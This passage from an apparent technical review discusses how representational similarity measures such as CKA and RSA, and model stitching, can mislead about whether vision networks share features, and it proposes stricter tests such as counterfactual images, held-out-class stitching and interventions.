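Networks that did better on word pairs also tended to be better at recognising the ImageNet photographs from the averaged vectors (correlation 0.797). Devillers and colleagues point out that words people rate as similar, such as "tiger" and "jaguar", often name things that look alike. A network could therefore do well on the word-pair test with good visual features and no knowledge of language. The analogies partly avoid this problem, but the study fixed only 4% of the word vectors, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small benefit from captions.

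### Similarity and accuracy on 23 datasets

The 64 vision models of Ciernik and colleagues allow a larger comparison. For each of the 23 datasets, they trained a linear classifier on each model's vectors with three random seeds and averaged the accuracy on test images. The *performance gap* between two models is the absolute difference between their accuracies. If similar models perform alike, pairs with a high CKA should have small gaps, giving a negative correlation.

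| Kind of dataset | Examples | Correlation between CKA and performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single-domain | Flowers, pets, cars | Strongly negative, except for house numbers |
| Structured | Textures, facial expressions | Strongly negative, but only three datasets |
| Multi-domain | ImageNet-1k, CIFAR-10, Caltech-101 | Varies widely; very weak for ImageNet-1k |
| Specialised | Tissue images, satellite images | Consistently weak |

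On ImageNet-1k, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations, but there were no such pairs on the single-domain datasets. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that telling flowers apart requires particular details, so all successful models have to represent them. A varied dataset like ImageNet-1k offers more ways to succeed, because models can also use backgrounds and other context.

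Some differences among the multi-domain datasets fit this account. The photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are too small to show much background, and the Pascal VOC images used here are cropped tightly around each object. Ciernik and colleagues expect such datasets to behave more like single-domain ones, but they did not measure how much context each dataset contains. They also mention that some of the models had trained on ImageNet, which could have given them features that work well only on that dataset.

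The 2021 plot used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a dataset on which similarity predicts accuracy especially poorly. A plot based on flowers might predict accuracy on flowers much better.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of behaviour. Two models that each misclassify 20% of images have a performance gap of zero, but they might fail on the same images or on completely different ones. If the errors don't overlap at all, only one of the models is right on 40% of the images. A strong correlation between similarity scores and the performance gap therefore doesn't show that similar models make the same mistakes. When ReSi compared the individual predictions of ResNet-18s, similarity scores correlated only modestly with the differences between those predictions.

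### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher takes the layers of network A up to some point, adds a small new layer, and continues with the remaining layers of network B. For an input x, the joined network computes

B_back( s( A_front(x) ) )

where s is the new layer. Training changes only s, while the two networks stay frozen. In the usual version, the networks count as compatible at that point if the joined network is at least as accurate as B alone.

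The new layer has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends a control that takes the front from an untrained network to show how much the new layer learns on its own. The paper also uses kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, to derive an upper limit on the error after stitching. High alignment thus implies that stitching can work, but successful stitching doesn't imply high alignment.

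Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that they found early convolutional layers to be more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal and colleagues expected networks with very different internal representations to fail the test. They used the name "Anna Karenina" for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues showed that a learned linear map could connect frozen vision encoders to frozen language models. Such results are often cited as support for a shared representation of the world.

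*Model Stitching* (2022) extended the method to layers of different shapes and gave an early reason for caution. In small ResNets, the joined network could be highly accurate even when the front ended at a late layer of one network and the back began at a much earlier layer of the other. Such a network does some of the processing twice, so the two layers are very unlikely to have the same role in their own networks.

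### Stitching a colour network to a shape network

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained two networks to use different information. They started with images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. A network can classify these images by shape or by colour. They trained one network on digits with random background colours, so that it would use shape, and another to name the colour while the digits varied at random, so that it would use colour. Both were more than 98% accurate on the original images.

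Smith and colleagues joined the front of a network that relied on colour to the back of one that relied on shape, and the combination worked at all five points where they tried it. The joined network was more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks had compatible representations, although they relied on different features.

The colour network might still have passed on information about shape that it didn't use itself. Smith and colleagues therefore joined a network trained on plain patches of colour to one trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the connection using only colour patches. The joined network reached 100% accuracy even though the input contained no digits, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

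They then replaced the front network with random numbers, drawing one random vector for each of ten classes and adding noise to produce 6,000 examples per class. These examples also stitched successfully to the shape network.

The same thing happened with larger networks. In these tests, Smith and colleagues joined ResNet-50s just before the classification layer:

| Front | Back | Accuracy to match | Joined accuracy |
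|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, 10 classes | Birdsong classifier | 78.0% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet classifier | Stylised ImageNet classifier | 60.2% | 74.3% |
| Stylised ImageNet classifier | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 49.2% |
| Random clusters | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 100% |

In the first row, each of ten ImageNet classes is paired with one bird species. The back of the birdsong network sorts photographs into these classes more accurately than it sorts bird recordings in its own task. A shared understanding of the world is unlikely to explain this result.

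A better explanation is that both representations contain well-separated clusters. Suppose the front network's class averages are m₁ to m_K, and the points where the back network expects those classes are t₁ to t_K. If the averages are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a matrix W for which

W·mₖ = tₖ for every class k

With 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions, randomly chosen averages are almost certain to meet this condition. A linear layer can therefore map each class's average to any target, whatever the classes represent. If the clusters are tight enough, nearly every example also lands close to its class's target.

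Smith and colleagues confirmed two consequences of this explanation. When they increased the noise around the random vectors so that the clusters overlapped more, the joined network became less accurate. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers, even though the network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart.

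Failed stitching is also hard to interpret. The stylised network stitched poorly to the ImageNet classifier, but it was also much less accurate on its own training task, and longer training of the connecting layer might have helped. When Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself without changing the labels, accuracy rose, so the connecting layer was doing more than translating between two representations.

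Compatibility doesn't require the same geometry either. In the earlier example, stretching one unit of a layer tenfold lowered linear CKA to 0.21, but the next layer could undo the change exactly. Merullo and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a language model can use information from a vision encoder, but it doesn't show that the two models arrange images and words in similar ways.

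*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to the method not accounting for *invariances*, the changes to an input that don't affect a network's response. For instance, a change of colour affects a network that relies on colour but not one that relies on shape. The paper tests compatibility backwards as well as forwards, which separates networks that rely on different cues. This test also reveals differences between adversarially robust and ordinary networks that standard stitching misses.

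### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can have different internal representations even when their outputs match on every possible input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on all positions produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit's activations across all positions also form an image, which shows what the unit contributes.

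One network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from sets of 15. The network draws a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture but random starting weights, then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

The two networks' hidden layers are very different. In the bred network, symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden images look like a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

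These differences affect how the picture changes when a single weight is changed. In the bred network, changing one weight makes the mouth taller, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense and usually breaks the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also found this contrast when they changed the weights along random directions, so it doesn't depend on examining one unit at a time.

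Kumar and colleagues chose which weights to show, but they published the full set of results. The evidence is harder to extend to large networks, since it comes from a few small ones and the comparison involves an unusual training method. They hypothesize that large models have similar disorder. The skull example still clearly shows that networks with matching outputs can differ in internal structure.

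*Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* (Braun et al., 2025) reaches a related conclusion mathematically for deep networks whose layers are all linear. Two such networks can behave alike even if their representations differ, and similar representations don't guarantee similar behavior. These mismatches are more limited if the networks must also tolerate random errors in their weights.

A network with two weights shows why. Suppose its output is w₂·w₁·x, and it has to return x unchanged. Both w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 achieve this. If each weight has a small random error with variance v, the variance of the output is about

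v·(w₁² + w₂²)·x²

This is 2v·x² for the first choice and 100v·x² for the second, so the second network gives the same answers but is about 50 times as sensitive to errors in its weights. Similar representations in separately trained networks may therefore reflect a shared pressure towards robust solutions as well as a shared task.

### High similarity from different features

The opposite error is to infer from a high similarity score that two networks use the same features. According to Smith and colleagues, Dujmović and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in 2022 to argue that RSA can't distinguish between models with different feature encodings if the features occur together in the probe set.

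Imagine photographs of bananas and tomatoes, half of each. One network represents only whether a fruit is long or round, and the other only whether it is yellow or red. For each network, the distance between two photographs is 0 if they match on its feature and 1 if they don't. If all the bananas are yellow and all the tomatoes red, the two RDMs are identical. But red bananas and yellow tomatoes also exist, and adding them in equal numbers changes the score:

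| Fruit in its usual colour | RSA between the shape and colour networks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 |

These values are for a large number of photographs. If shape and colour have a correlation of ρ across the photographs, RSA is ρ². Linear CKA gives the same scores here, so switching to it would not reveal the problem. Shuffling the photographs would not reveal it either, because the two networks' distances are related in this probe set.

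Natural photographs contain many such correlations. Boats usually appear on water and cars on roads, so a network that represents objects and one that represents backgrounds could both separate the boats from the cars. Averaging over a class, as Devillers and colleagues did, makes the two networks harder to tell apart because it hides the unusual photographs, such as a boat on a trailer, that could distinguish them.

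Similarity scores can also give too much weight to some features even when the networks use all of them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that simple features can dominate a representation more than their role in the network's behaviour warrants. A distance-based measure then mostly compares the simple features.

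Suppose two networks each use one simple and one complex feature, which matter equally for their decisions, and the simple feature has nine times the variance of the complex one. If the features they don't share are unrelated, linear CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, when they share only the simple feature, and 1/82, or 0.01, when they share only the complex one. A plot based on CKA would place the networks almost on top of each other in the first case and far apart in the second, even though they share one of two equally important features in both.

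### What would show that two networks work the same way?

The most direct test uses new images in which the features the networks may rely on indicate different answers. Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks are both accurate on images where each digit has its own colour. If a 7 appears on the background colour used for 3, the shape network should answer 7 and the colour network 3. A similar test for CLIP and DINO could put the word "horse" on a photograph of a house, since CLIP's representation is more sensitive to written text. Networks that give the same answers on many such images are more likely to rely on the same features than networks that merely have equal accuracy.

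Comparing models' answers image by image is more informative than comparing averages, especially if the images include corrupted or adversarial ones. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying the similarity of neural representations using decision variable correlation*, developed a similar method for networks and brains. It predicts a decision from each system's representation, then measures how closely the two systems' predictions agree from trial to trial.

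Stitching could be a much stricter test if researchers trained the connecting layer on only some of the classes. They might fit it on 800 ImageNet classes and test it on the other 200. Random clusters would then fail, because the positions of the first 800 don't predict the positions of the rest. If the layer placed unseen classes correctly, the relation it learned between the representations would hold beyond the classes used to fit it. Useful controls would include shifted labels, untrained networks, and swapping the front and back networks.

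Even this would show only that the information corresponds, not that both networks use it in the same way. For that, researchers have to intervene in the networks:

1. Fit a map between the two representations on one set of images.
2. Find a direction in the first network that affects a particular decision, such as whether an animal is a dog or a wolf.
3. Use the map to find the corresponding direction in the second network.
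4. On new images, replace each network's value along its direction with the value from another image, and compare how the answers change.

If the same replacements change both networks' outputs from dog to wolf, and replacements along random directions of similar variance don't, the two networks probably use that feature in a similar way. Using values from real images is safer than deleting the direction, because deletion can produce activations that the later layers have never received. The result would apply only to the dog-wolf distinction, so showing that two networks share a mechanism more generally would require the same test on many other decisions.
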